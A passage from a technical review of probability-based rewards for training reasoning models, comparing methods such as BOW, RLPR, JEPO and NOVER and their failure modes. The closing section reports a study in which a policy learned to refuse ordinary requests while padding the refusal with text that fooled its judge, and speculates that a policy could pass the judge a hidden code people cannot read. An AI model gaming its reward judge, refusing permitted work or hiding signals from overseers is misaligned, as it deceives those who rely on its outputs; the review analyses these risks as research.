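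The result also held when *Uncalibrated Reasoning* trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly changed, at 67% and 68%.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the theory to more than two outcomes. They show that subtracting the mean preserves the direction of the average update, which only shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/G, or 0.8 in groups of five. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the policy aim for different probabilities. In large groups, the new target for outcome k is

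q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / (σ_k + ε)

where q(k) is the true probability and σ_k is how much the reward varies between responses when k is the outcome.

For "nurse" and "doctor", this leads to a runaway process. Suppose the policy's traces vary slightly around the honest 60%. A small change in a probability p changes ln p by that amount divided by p, so the logarithmic reward varies more when the gold word is "doctor". With a negligible ε, the target odds of "nurse" to "doctor" become 0.6 × 0.6 to 0.4 × 0.4, or 69% for "nurse". Once the policy reaches 69%, the same calculation gives a target of 77%, then 84%, and the target keeps rising toward certainty. Ye and colleagues note that with more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the distribution or shift probability between outcomes.

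They tested this by training a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for news and forecast events. Dividing by the standard deviation made its probabilities worse but left the accuracy of its top choice largely unchanged, as in the gene experiment. Shen and colleagues test BOW on ten reasoning benchmarks that also measure only accuracy, so their results would probably not reveal worse probabilities.

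## Probability, log-probability or gain over a baseline

BOW's reward is one of several rewards that use the probability of a known correct answer. Most of the others come from work on question answering, where the reference answer usually has several tokens. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities of these tokens, each given the trace and the earlier answer tokens.

VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which gives the probability of the whole answer. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes their mean. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces JEPO, which averages the answer's probability over a group of traces and then takes the logarithm. *NOVER* (2025) ranks the traces by the answer's perplexity, which is higher when the answer is less probable. The table also includes RLP, the graded next-word reward by Hatamizadeh and colleagues.

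| Method | Reward for a trace | Model that computes it | Tokens it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOW | p₁, after flattening and truncation | Separate frozen judge | First token of the gold word |
| VeriFree | p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ | Policy | Whole answer |
| RLPR | Mean of p₁, …, pₙ, minus the same mean without a trace | Policy | Whole answer |
| Log-probability | ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ | Policy | Whole answer |
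| JEPO | ln of the group's average p₁ · … · pₙ | Policy | Whole answer |
| NOVER | Rank by perplexity | Delayed copy of the policy | Whole answer |
| RLP | ln p₁ − ln p₁ without a trace | Policy, and a delayed copy for the second term | One next token |

Of these methods, only BOW uses a separate judge. *NOVER* updates its scorer every 100 steps by mixing in 10% of the policy's current weights, because a changing policy can drift away from a frozen scorer. The advantage of a frozen judge is that its standard stays fixed. When the policy scores itself, the reward can rise just because the policy has become better at producing the answer, whatever the trace contains.

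### Combining several tokens

Yu, Ji and colleagues chose the mean because a product is very sensitive to a single token. In their example, two traces give the three tokens of an answer nearly the same probabilities:

| | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Geometric mean | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Sum of logarithms | −5.07 | −3.46 |

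The product of the token probabilities differs by a factor of five, and their arithmetic mean differs by less than 3%. If the first token is improbable only because the model would have used a synonym, the mean is the better measure.

In the RLPR paper's tests with Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 53.6% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based right-or-wrong reward and 49.4% for VeriFree. The gap between RLPR and VeriFree is weak evidence on whether averaging token probabilities works better than multiplying them, because VeriFree also used a different prompt, only answers shorter than seven tokens and an extra fine-tuning loss.

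The mean has a weakness of its own. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, point out that easy tokens can dominate it, so a trivial trace earns a good reward without helping on the hard ones. They try the geometric mean, which a single improbable token pulls down sharply, and a weighted sum:

r = Σ wᵢ pᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to −ln pᵢ(no trace)

The weights are largest for tokens that the model finds hard to predict without reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained three models on 200,000 question-answer pairs and re-implemented the earlier rewards. The weighted sum had the best average on both Llama models. On GSM8K, it brought Llama-3.1-8B to 76.0%, against 65.0% for the mean and about 54% for both the product and the sum of logarithms. With Mistral-7B, the geometric mean was best, at 47.0% over nine benchmarks. The sum of logarithms was worst, at 37.6%, below the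 40.0% reached by ordinary fine-tuning.

None of these methods directly helps BOW, which scores only one gold token. The product and both kinds of mean then equal p₁. A weight would multiply every reward in the group by the same number, which normalization cancels. The remaining choice is mainly between the probability and its logarithm. A version of BOW that scored every token of a long word would also need a way to combine their probabilities.

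NOVER's perplexity is a special case, because it depends on the length of the trace as well as the answer:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / (n · N) ), where N = max(1, 1 + ln(trace length))

*NOVER* includes N to offset a length bias in perplexity, but when the answer is a single word, N can reverse the order of two traces. A 20-token trace that gives the correct word a probability of 0.20 has a perplexity of 1.50. A 200-token trace that gives it a probability of 0.15 has a perplexity of 1.35, and ranks higher because lower perplexity is better. *NOVER* counters this with a second reward for traces that are both shorter and better than others in the group.

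Without the length term, ranking five traces by probability or by its logarithm would give the same order, and so the same rewards. Ranks discard the size of each difference, so they cancel the logarithm's heavy penalty for confident mistakes, as division by the standard deviation does.

### One reward for a whole group

JEPO starts from an inequality. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

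ln E[π(y | C, τ)] ≥ E[ln π(y | C, τ)]

The left side is the log-probability of the right answer y when one averages over every trace the policy might write. The right side is what an ordinary log-probability reward maximizes. Tang and colleagues want to maximize the left side, but they can't estimate its gradient without bias from a few samples. They therefore average over the G traces in a group before taking the logarithm:

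R = ln( (1/G) Σⱼ π(y | C, τⱼ) )

The expected value of R approaches the left side as G grows. All the traces share R, so the method credits trace i with the difference it makes, which is R minus the same quantity computed from the other G − 1 traces.

Suppose that five traces give the gold word probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.001. If the advantage compares each trace with the other four and there is no division by the standard deviation, the results are:

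| Reward | Trace at 0.30 | Each trace at 0.10 | Trace at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.22 | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Log-probability | 2.25 | 0.88 | −4.88 |
| JEPO | 0.47 | −0.04 | −0.22 |

The log-probability reward mostly teaches the policy to avoid the worst trace. JEPO mostly teaches it to repeat the best one, as the probability reward does. This resemblance is no accident, because

∇ ln E[π(y | C, τ)] = ∇E[π(y | C, τ)] / E[π(y | C, τ)]

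For any one context, JEPO with a large group therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as the probability reward. The only difference is that it pushes harder where the right answer is improbable.

JEPO also allows individual traces to be overconfident. If the next word is "nurse" 60% of the time and "doctor" 40% of the time, a policy could write confident "nurse" and "doctor" traces in those proportions. The average prediction over a large group of traces would be perfectly calibrated. An ordinary logarithmic reward would favor mentioning both words in every trace, which is closer to BOW's goal.

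Kwiatkowski and colleagues found some evidence for this difference. After training a Llama model on MATH problems in groups of four, they measured the average log-probability of the right answer. JEPO did worse than the log-probability reward with a single trace (−1.23 against −0.83), but nearly as well when they averaged the probability over 32 traces (−0.79 against −0.72).

Tang and colleagues found that JEPO matched a hard-match reward on held-out MATH problems and that the ordinary log-probability reward did worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw no strong difference when the model gave its most probable answer, and did not think JEPO's extra complexity was worthwhile. JEPO would be easy to add to BOW, since it needs only some arithmetic on five probabilities that the judge already provides, but it would suit the goal of neutral traces less well than a plain logarithm.

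### Gain over a no-reasoning baseline

RLP's reward for trace i is

rᵢ = ln p(y | C, τᵢ) − ln p̄(y | C)

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the policy that predicts the next token without a trace. The reward is positive if reasoning helped. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the copy should lag behind the policy, partly to prevent reward hacking. If it kept up exactly, the gain would shrink toward zero, and if it never changed, it would become a poor comparison.

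However, the baseline has no effect on their update. They compute the advantage as

Aᵢ = G/(G − 1) · (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G))

The term ln p̄(y | C) is the same for every trace in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it. This leaves an ordinary log-probability reward for one token. *NOVER* makes the same observation about GRPO and omits the baseline as redundant. RLP's advantage over Reinforcement Pre-Training therefore can't come from subtracting the baseline, though the logarithm may well be responsible. The gain is still worth recording because it shows whether the traces help at all.

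Subtracting a baseline does make a difference if the method then sets negative values to 0. RLPR clips the difference to between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues replace negative gains with 0. Suppose the probability is 0.10 without a trace, and 0.20, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02 with five different traces. The rewards are then 0.10, 0.05, 0, 0 and 0, so the update no longer distinguishes a slightly harmful trace from a very harmful one. If no trace beats the baseline, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group of traces.

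This could be common early in training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed that their untrained model predicted long reference answers better directly after the question than after its own trace. Yu, Ji and colleagues nevertheless report that the clipped baseline made their training more stable. A judge that receives only the trace has no natural equivalent of this baseline, because removing the trace leaves it with no input.

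RLPR also drops questions whose rewards have a low standard deviation, using a threshold that follows the recent average. This filter would be easier to adopt, and it removes the groups in which normalization would turn tiny differences in reward into full-sized updates.

### The comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Meta's research laboratory FAIR and two universities published the most useful comparison of these rewards. They tested the rewards with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short answers that a program can check. Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, have long answers and about 50,000 training examples each.

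For the mathematics problems with short answers, they measured success in two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token of the answer, while sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. They also measured the perplexity of the reference answer, here without NOVER's length term. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose between two equally likely ones. Llama's results on MATH, with 32 traces per group, were:

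| Training | Greedy success (%) | Sampled success (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| Hard-match reward | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Mean log-probability | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, no trace | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

The choice of reward hardly matters with greedy decoding. The five reward-trained models are within 1.5 points of each other, and each figure is an average of only two runs. Rewarding the mean token probability does no better than rewarding the product of the token probabilities, so RLPR's lead over VeriFree probably had other causes.

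Using the logarithm lowers sampled success by almost seven points and makes the perplexity six times lower than hard matching does. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute both results to how mistakes are scored. When a model is wrong, the probability reward is almost the same whether the model gave the right answer a 1% chance or none. The logarithm is far lower when the chance is zero, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. Sampling then picks a wrong answer more often, but greedy decoding always takes the most likely one.

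The other mathematics runs with 32 traces show the same pattern, with larger differences. Compared with hard matching, the log-probability reward lowered sampled success by 11 to 13 points, while greedy success was between 0.4 points lower and 3.9 points higher. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, hard matching worsened perplexity from 13.1 before training to 34.9, while the log-probability reward improved it to 1.8.

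The runs with four traces per group are closer to BOW's groups of five. The probability reward's lower variance should help most in groups this small, but it brought no clear gain. On MATH, Llama's greedy success was 40.5% with the probability reward and 42.1% with hard matching, and Qwen's was 54.6% and 53.2%. On DeepScaleR, the two rewards were within a point of each other for both models. This is decent evidence that lower variance helps little on problems like these. It may help more in next-word prediction, where a match can be much rarer.

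*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) similarly compares a binary reward with the log-probability, using Qwen2.5 and the same mix of mathematics and general questions for both. On seven mathematics and science benchmarks, the binary reward averaged 31.48% and the log-probability 31.49%. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the log-probability scored higher, at 36.4% against 34.6%. This fits the idea that graded rewards help more outside mathematics, although the difference is small.

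Their own method addresses a different weakness, which is that every token in a trace gets the same credit. They show the model the correct answer and compare the probability it then assigns to each token of the trace with the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model that is not given the answer. Tokens that fit the answer better get more credit. This raised the two averages to 34.0% and 37.0%, but it worked only with limits on how far a token's credit could move. Without those limits, the general average fell from 37.0% to 34.3%, below the plain log-probability reward.

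BOW could do the same by showing the gold word to a copy of the policy during scoring. Piao and Park warn that the extra credit may go to tokens that merely reveal the answer. That would be a concern in BOW, where a trace can already easily earn a high reward by naming the gold word.

### Why long answers defeat the probability reward

The probability reward failed on the long answers. It left Llama's perplexity on NuminaProof at 3.62 and raised it on Alpaca from 3.85 to 4.84. With the log-probability reward, perplexity fell to 3.04 on NuminaProof and 2.56 on Alpaca, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The mean log-probability, mean token probability and JEPO all came within 0.03 of those values.

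Raw probability fails as a reward for long proofs because the values are too small. At a perplexity of 3.62, a proof of 300 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸. A trace that lowered the perplexity to 3.04 would make the proof more than 10²² times as likely, but the reward would still be only about 10⁻¹⁴⁵. 32-bit floating-point numbers round both values to zero, but they can easily represent the corresponding improvement in log-probability, from −386 to −334.

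The success of log-probability here is less impressive than it sounds, because the traces shrank to a few tokens and the model was in effect doing ordinary fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues got JEPO to beat fine-tuning on proofs, but they trained about ten times as long, with larger batches, according to Kwiatkowski and colleagues.

Answer length also matters when weighting the examples. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer stops long answers from dominating, though it made little difference to Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results. Tang and colleagues advise against it for their method, JEPO, which worked poorly on proofs when they divided by length. JEPO averages the probability over traces before taking the logarithm, so the division changes the relative weight of the traces as well as the scale.

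### A single gold word and the need for a floor

With a single gold token, the reward is one probability, not a product of many that shrinks toward zero. BOW's probability reward should therefore not fail the way VeriFree did on proofs. But the probability can still be small if the gold word is an unusual verb or a minor character's name. The judge may assign such a word 0.001 after a good trace and 0.0001 after a poor one.

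The slope of p is 1 everywhere, while the slope of ln p is 1/p, so the two rewards differ most when p is small. An increase from 0.001 to 0.010 adds 0.009 to a probability reward, the same as an increase from 0.500 to 0.509. The logarithm adds 2.30 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale between contexts, but not between traces for the same context. After that division, the five traces in the JEPO example would have advantages of 1.84, −0.21 (three times) and −1.22 with the probability, and 0.90, 0.35 (three times) and −1.95 with the logarithm, so the three middle traces would be slightly discouraged by the first reward and encouraged by the second.

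BOW's truncation creates a problem for the logarithm, because a gold token outside the judge's top 100 gets a probability of 0, and ln 0 is minus infinity. A single such trace would make the group's mean infinite too, and the advantages of all five traces would be undefined. A logarithmic reward therefore needs a floor:

r = ln( max(p, ε) )

The choice of ε can matter more than the choice of the logarithm. Take five traces with BOW rewards of 0.035, 0.015, 0.015, 0.009 and 0, similar to those in the earlier toy case. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

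| Reward | 0.035 | 0.015 (each) | 0.009 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.76 | 0.02 | −0.50 | −1.29 |
| Logarithm, ε = 0.005 | 1.55 | 0.24 | −0.56 | −1.47 |
| Logarithm, ε = 0.000001 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −1.99 |

With the tiny floor, the update mainly discourages the last trace. It even encourages the trace at 0.009, at the edge of the cutoff. A trivial change in wording that moved the gold token from rank 100 to rank 101 would turn that mild reward into the strongest penalty in the group.

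It would be better to take the logarithm of the judge's original probability, before any flattening or truncation. A low floor would then only have to remove noise. Flattening would serve no purpose, because without renormalization a temperature of 5 divides every logarithm by 5, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that.

The better perplexity that Kwiatkowski and colleagues found may not carry over to BOW. They subtracted the mean reward of the other traces but did not divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty for confident mistakes kept its full size. They also trained the policy directly to predict the answer after each trace, which BOW cannot do because its judge is frozen. A fair test in BOW would use the original log-probability with a low floor and would not divide by the standard deviation. It should measure the judge's perplexity on new text as well as benchmark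 accuracy, since greedy accuracy would probably show no difference.

### Asking the judge for a "yes"

Some methods use a reference answer without requiring an exact match. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) define the reward as the model's expected probability of producing the reference answer, given the answer it has just produced. An answer of "8/5" could then earn a high reward when the reference is "1.6".

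Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, remove the reference altogether. A separate judge model reads the policy's solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt makes it answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the reasoning is right. The reward comes from the probabilities of these two tokens:

s = σ( (ln P(Yes) − ln P(No)) / T )

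Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and T is a temperature. At T = 1, s is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. Values below a threshold become 0. Like BOW's, this computation uses one judge pass, one token position, a temperature and a cutoff, but it always looks up the token "Yes".

To test the judges, Shen, Tu and Wang gave them pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. With a reward based on probability, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B gave the correct solution the higher reward in 88% of pairs from GSM8K and 93% from SVAMP. When it instead wrote a score from 1 to 10 using a list of criteria, it did so in only 74.5% and 82% of pairs. This is a good argument for using the judge's probability instead of asking it for a score.

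The main attraction of the judge's reward is that any question can serve as training data. A very small model, with 125 million parameters, reached 33.1% on GSM8K after training on about 385,000 questions without using their answers. Training with a right-or-wrong reward on the 7,356 labelled questions gave 30.5%, and using both together gave 35.1%. The judge's reward probably did better here because it used many more questions, not because it gave better feedback on each one.

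Unlike BOW, a yes-or-no judge doesn't tie the reward to a fact outside the judge. In BOW, the judge's probabilities determine the size of the reward, but the source text determines which probability counts. A phrase that makes "pears" more likely raises the reward when the next word is "pears" and lowers it otherwise. With a yes-or-no judge, the same token counts every time, so any phrasing that makes the judge more likely to answer yes raises the reward on every question. In some runs without labelled data, accuracy collapsed while the judge's reward stayed high. Adding a right-or-wrong reward on labelled questions prevented this.

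Dropping the gold word would be a poor choice for next-word training. It would save no labelling, because every text already contains its next word. A judge that scored only whether the reasoning sounded right would also give a high score to a well-argued case for "apples" when the text said "pears". That may be a fairer assessment of the reasoning, but nothing would reward the policy for finding the clue that pointed to "pears".

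## How training goes wrong and how to detect it

A rising judge reward means the judge predicts the correct words better from the traces. The traces may still be getting narrower, more alike, shorter or harder for a person to understand. These failures have different causes, and you can't detect any of them from the average reward.

### Traces that name a favorite word

Shen and colleagues compared what four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about the sentence "The thunderstorm was getting closer, so I rolled up the":

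- The untrained model expects "window" or "curtains".
- The hard-match model considers a window or a door and boxes "window".
- BOW-Core lists window, car window, shade, curtain and blanket, but repeats several times that "window" is the most likely.
- BOW-Reg gives windows, curtains and tents as examples. It concludes that the next word will relate to the weather, outdoor activities, rolling something up, the speaker's surroundings or the rest of the story.

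This example doesn't show the judge reward making traces narrower, because the untrained model's trace is already narrow and BOW-Core's names more candidates. But a linear reward favors traces that commit to one word, so there is good reason to expect narrowing in longer training. It would show up as the judge's prediction being much more concentrated when it sees the trace than when it sees the context. If the judge gives its top word 90% probability on average, but that word is the gold word only 60% of the time, the traces overstate how certain the next word is.

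BOW-Reg subtracts a penalty from the judge reward:

R(τ) = P_judge(gold token | τ) − 0.1 · Σ_w |P_judge(w | τ) − P_judge(w | C)|

The sum is the L1 distance between the judge's prediction from the trace and its prediction from the context. It is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 2 when they assign probability to entirely different words.

Suppose that only "window" and "tent" can follow, and that the judge's prediction from the context matches their true frequencies. A broad trace leads the judge to the same prediction, so it has no penalty. A narrow trace makes the judge 99% sure of "window". At a temperature of 1, the average rewards are:

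| True split, window to tent | Broad trace | Narrow trace before penalty | Penalty | Narrow trace after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 0.505 | 0.549 | 0.088 | 0.461 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.520 | 0.598 | 0.078 | 0.520 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.580 | 0.696 | 0.058 | 0.638 |

With two candidate words, a penalty weight of 0.1 stops the model from committing to one only when the likelier word has a probability below 60%. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty further. If a group contains one narrow trace, which commits to the likelier word, and one that doesn't commit, the penalty is too small to change which trace scores higher for either gold word. After the division, the narrow trace therefore scores higher on average even when the two words' probabilities are 55% and 45%.

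BOW-Reg's traces nevertheless became much broader, which suggests that the penalty has more influence in practice than in this example, probably because it is larger relative to the reward. In the earlier toy case, a temperature of 5 and renormalization over the top 100 tokens cut the reward for the judge's top word to 0.035, while each token near the bottom of the list still had a probability of 0.009. If BOW-Reg measures the L1 distance between these flattened distributions, small differences add up. Suppose the lists for the trace and the context share only 60 of their 100 tokens. The other 40 tokens in each list then add about 0.74 to the distance, which makes the penalty 0.074, about twice the reward for the top word. If the lists shared 70 tokens, the penalty would be about 0.019 lower, a difference nearly as large as the reward a trace gains by moving the gold word from second place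 to first.

The effect of a penalty weight of 0.1 therefore depends on how much the reward varies between traces. The penalty has a mild effect with ordinary probabilities, can become the main part of the reward with flattened ones, and would hardly matter with a logarithmic reward, where traces can differ by several units. Anyone who changes the temperature, the cutoff or the form of the reward has to choose the weight again. A sensible method is to log how much the reward and the penalty each vary within a group, and adjust the weight until the penalty varies less than the reward.

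A more basic objection is that the penalty pulls the judge's prediction back toward the untrained judge's guess from the context. In a mystery, that guess may miss the decisive clue. If the guess is the butler and a good trace shows that it must have been the gardener, the trace has to change the judge's prediction a lot, and the penalty grows with the size of the change. The guess also contains the judge's biases. Shen and colleagues object to showing the judge the context because it may rate "nurse" as more likely than "doctor" for Mary, but BOW-Reg uses this kind of prediction as its standard. And if the guess is too narrow, the penalty discourages a trace that corrects it.

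Traces can also become too broad. BOW-Reg's conclusion about the thunderstorm excludes very little. In a medical example that ends with "initiate broad-spectrum", its trace suggests starting an IV or ordering more tests, neither of which could follow that word. Human raters preferred BOW-Reg's traces for comprehensiveness, but chose them much less often for describing the word the raters expected. A strictly proper reward, without division by the standard deviation, would address the cause of narrowing more directly and wouldn't need the judge's guess as a reference.

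### Rewards that converge as traces lengthen

GRPO can learn only from differences in reward between traces for the same context. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that these differences shrink as traces get longer. In the experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote eight traces of up to 1,536 tokens for each of 256 questions, half from MMLU-Pro and half from GPQA-Diamond, both difficult tests. The reward was the model's own probability for the reference answer after each trace.

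As the traces got longer, the rewards for traces with right and wrong answers moved closer together, and the variance in rewards within each group of eight fell. Kao and colleagues call this posterior concentration, where the posterior is the probability of the answer given the trace. If traces grow during training, the problem gets worse over time.

Length may not be the whole cause, because models tend to write more about harder questions. If a question is much too hard for the model, every trace might earn a low reward regardless of length. Kao and colleagues found that the affected groups came from questions on which the model was more uncertain before it began to reason. Comparing groups of short and long traces for the same questions would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

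They also offer a proof. It starts by writing the log-probability of the answer y as a difference:

ln P(y | C, τ) = ln P(τ, y | C) − ln P(τ | C)

Long texts that a language model generates tend to have a log-probability per token close to the average for their length. The proof replaces both terms on the right with these averages plus an error, which gives

ln P(y | C, τ) = −W_n + ρ(τ)

W_n is the expected entropy of the answer's tokens after a trace of n tokens, so it is the same for every trace of that length. The remainder ρ(τ) depends on the particular trace. If the average entropy per token eventually stops rising, W_n rarely differs much between similar lengths. The proof then requires the differences in ρ between traces to vanish as the traces get longer.

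That condition is nearly the same as the conclusion. For two traces of equal length, W_n cancels, and the difference in ρ is the entire difference in log reward. The earlier results that motivate the condition concern the average error per token, which can approach zero while the total error stays large. An error of 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens adds up to 10, enough to change a probability by a factor of about 22,000. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question when the condition holds, so the case for posterior concentration depends on their measurements.

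Their remedy, RLCPR, first measures the model's uncertainty about a direct answer, using the average entropy of the first three tokens after "In short, the answer is". It then discards 20% of the questions with the lowest uncertainty, 45% of those in the middle and 70% of those with the highest. Doing this before the model writes any traces saves the compute of generating groups it would learn little from.

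The other part is a length penalty, which applies only to groups that look concentrated. Even the shortest trace in the group must be longer than about 80% of the traces in the batch, and the gap between the group's highest and lowest rewards must be among the smallest fifth. In such a group, the penalty is

0.5 · (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

so the longest trace loses 0.5 and the shortest loses nothing. The penalty starts after 160 of the 600 training steps.

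RLCPR averaged 58.0% over seven benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for RLPR, which rewards the mean probability of the answer's tokens. The largest gain was four points on TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems. The score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 43.4% to 40.7%, perhaps because RLCPR favors easier questions and shorter reasoning. The reduction in generated tokens is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. After 320 steps, RLCPR had generated 0.75 billion tokens, compared with RLPR's 1.99 billion, and was already more accurate on MMLU-Pro.

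It is less clear why the method works:

| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | Minerva | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 78.9 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| Length penalty only | 79.5 | 59.7 | 15.0 |
| Question filter only | 76.9 | 56.6 | 14.6 |
| Both | 82.9 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
| Both, with the filter reversed | 67.5 | 47.7 | 10.2 |

The filter and the penalty each do little or nothing alone, but together they add up to 6.7 points. Kao and colleagues suggest that the penalty restores a useful signal in the questions that the filter keeps, but only repeated runs could show that the interaction is real. Reversing the filter, so that it mostly discards questions with low uncertainty, does far more damage than omitting the penalty, so the choice of questions seems to matter more than the length of the traces. Applying the penalty from the first step cut the TheoremQA score from 61.1% to 52.5%, so its timing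 matters too.

The proof relies on one model generating the trace and scoring the answer, so it doesn't cover BOW, which uses a separate judge. A similar effect could still arise if the policy learns to copy most of the context into every trace, because all five traces would then give the judge nearly the same information and their rewards would converge. The danger is probably modest at first, because the BOW traces that Shen and colleagues publish are a few hundred words long at most, much shorter than the longest ones in Kao and colleagues' experiment.

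RLCPR's question filter would suit BOW badly because it would remove many of the words BOW deliberately selects for being hard to predict without reasoning. RLPR's filter, which removes groups with little spread in their rewards, would be safer. A length penalty would be worth adding only if the spread does fall as traces get longer.

### Traces that shrink

The opposite problem appeared when Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewarded the log-probability of long reference answers. The average traces had these lengths in tokens, about five of which were formatting:

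| | Before training | After log-probability reward | After probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 470 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 225 |
| Llama, general instructions | 134 | 14 | 59 |
| Qwen, general instructions | 84 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 299 | 314 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 381 | 429 |

On proofs, the log-probability reward almost eliminated the reasoning. The probability reward left the traces' length nearly unchanged, but it also taught the model almost nothing there. On the MATH problems, the log-probability reward also shortened the traces at first, but their length then recovered.

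To find the cause, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions. Among traces for the same question, longer ones tended to make the reference answer less probable. The model had probably seen few long answers preceded by its own reasoning, so the reasoning mainly interfered with predicting the answer. When they pooled the traces from all the proof questions, the correlation between length and probability became slightly positive, because the questions differ in both length and difficulty. Group-relative training compares traces for the same question, so the correlation within each question is the one to monitor.

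They tried three ways to stop the shrinking:

- A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model kept the traces longer but made the answers less probable.
- A penalty for every token missing below a threshold of 100 to 500 tokens had the same result. They had set its size to cancel the reward that the model gained by shortening its traces.
- Fine-tuning the model beforehand to predict answers after its own traces got it used to having them there. In later training, the traces settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but the answers became no more probable than with ordinary fine-tuning.

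These failures suggest that the reasoning shrank because it did not help the model predict long answers. Forcing the model to keep reasoning only added text. Tang and colleagues' results with JEPO on proofs suggest that much longer training might change this.

BOW predicts a single word, which makes it more like the MATH runs than the proofs. Its judge can't use the context to predict that word, so an empty trace would earn very little reward. But a trace containing only the word "window" might earn as much as a careful argument for it. If BOW's traces collapsed in length, they would therefore probably look like extreme versions of the narrow traces described above. The thunderstorm example shows no such collapse, since BOW-Reg's trace is about three times as long as the untrained model's.

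Traces can also become too long or too short. When *NOVER* removed its safeguards, some runs produced long, garbled text and others shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword for the subject of the question. The paper attributes this to drift between the policy and the scorer, which NOVER's regular updates are meant to limit. Restoring the updates helped a good deal, but long, garbled text still appeared occasionally. Training became stable only with the extra reward for short, effective traces and a rule that gave badly formatted traces no reward.

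BOW never updates its judge, so the same mismatch could develop in a long run. Updating the judge would be a risky fix, because it could learn to read whatever odd text the policy produces. Stopping early and returning to a previous checkpoint seems safer.

### Text that influences only the judge

A policy can also find wording that raises the judge's probability for the gold word without helping a person guess it. The clearest evidence comes from judges that score general quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026) trained models to answer everyday requests, with a judge's score from 0 to 9 as the reward. They computed each score by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, so this reward, like BOW's, came from token probabilities. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the answers separately.

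With judges that scored immediately, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward, while the larger model's ratings fell. Among judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, bigger ones delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but neither judge size nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the decline. Before training, the judges had agreed well with the larger model on existing answers, so high agreement on ordinary text is weak evidence that a judge will remain reliable when a policy trains against it.

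When training used judges that reasoned before scoring, the larger model's ratings rose too, which suggested that the problem was solved. But when Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers, they found that in one run the policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that misled the judge. The same tactic worked on the larger model and on GPT-4.1, which served as the judge in a separate benchmark.

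BOW is harder to exploit in this way because its reward depends on the word in the source text, but exploits are still possible. A policy might learn phrases that make the judge answer with a plain word instead of a line break or quotation mark, which would raise the reward for almost every gold word. This is fairly harmless, but it could account for part of the rise in reward early in training.

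A hidden code would be more serious. The policy might predict "pears" and convey it through a pattern that the judge can interpret but a person can't. Training currently does little to encourage this, because naming the word openly works just as well. That could change if a developer added a rule against naming candidates, because conveying them indirectly would then earn a higher reward. The risk is probably greater when the policy and the judge start as the same model, as in BOW's Llama runs, because they share unusual associations.

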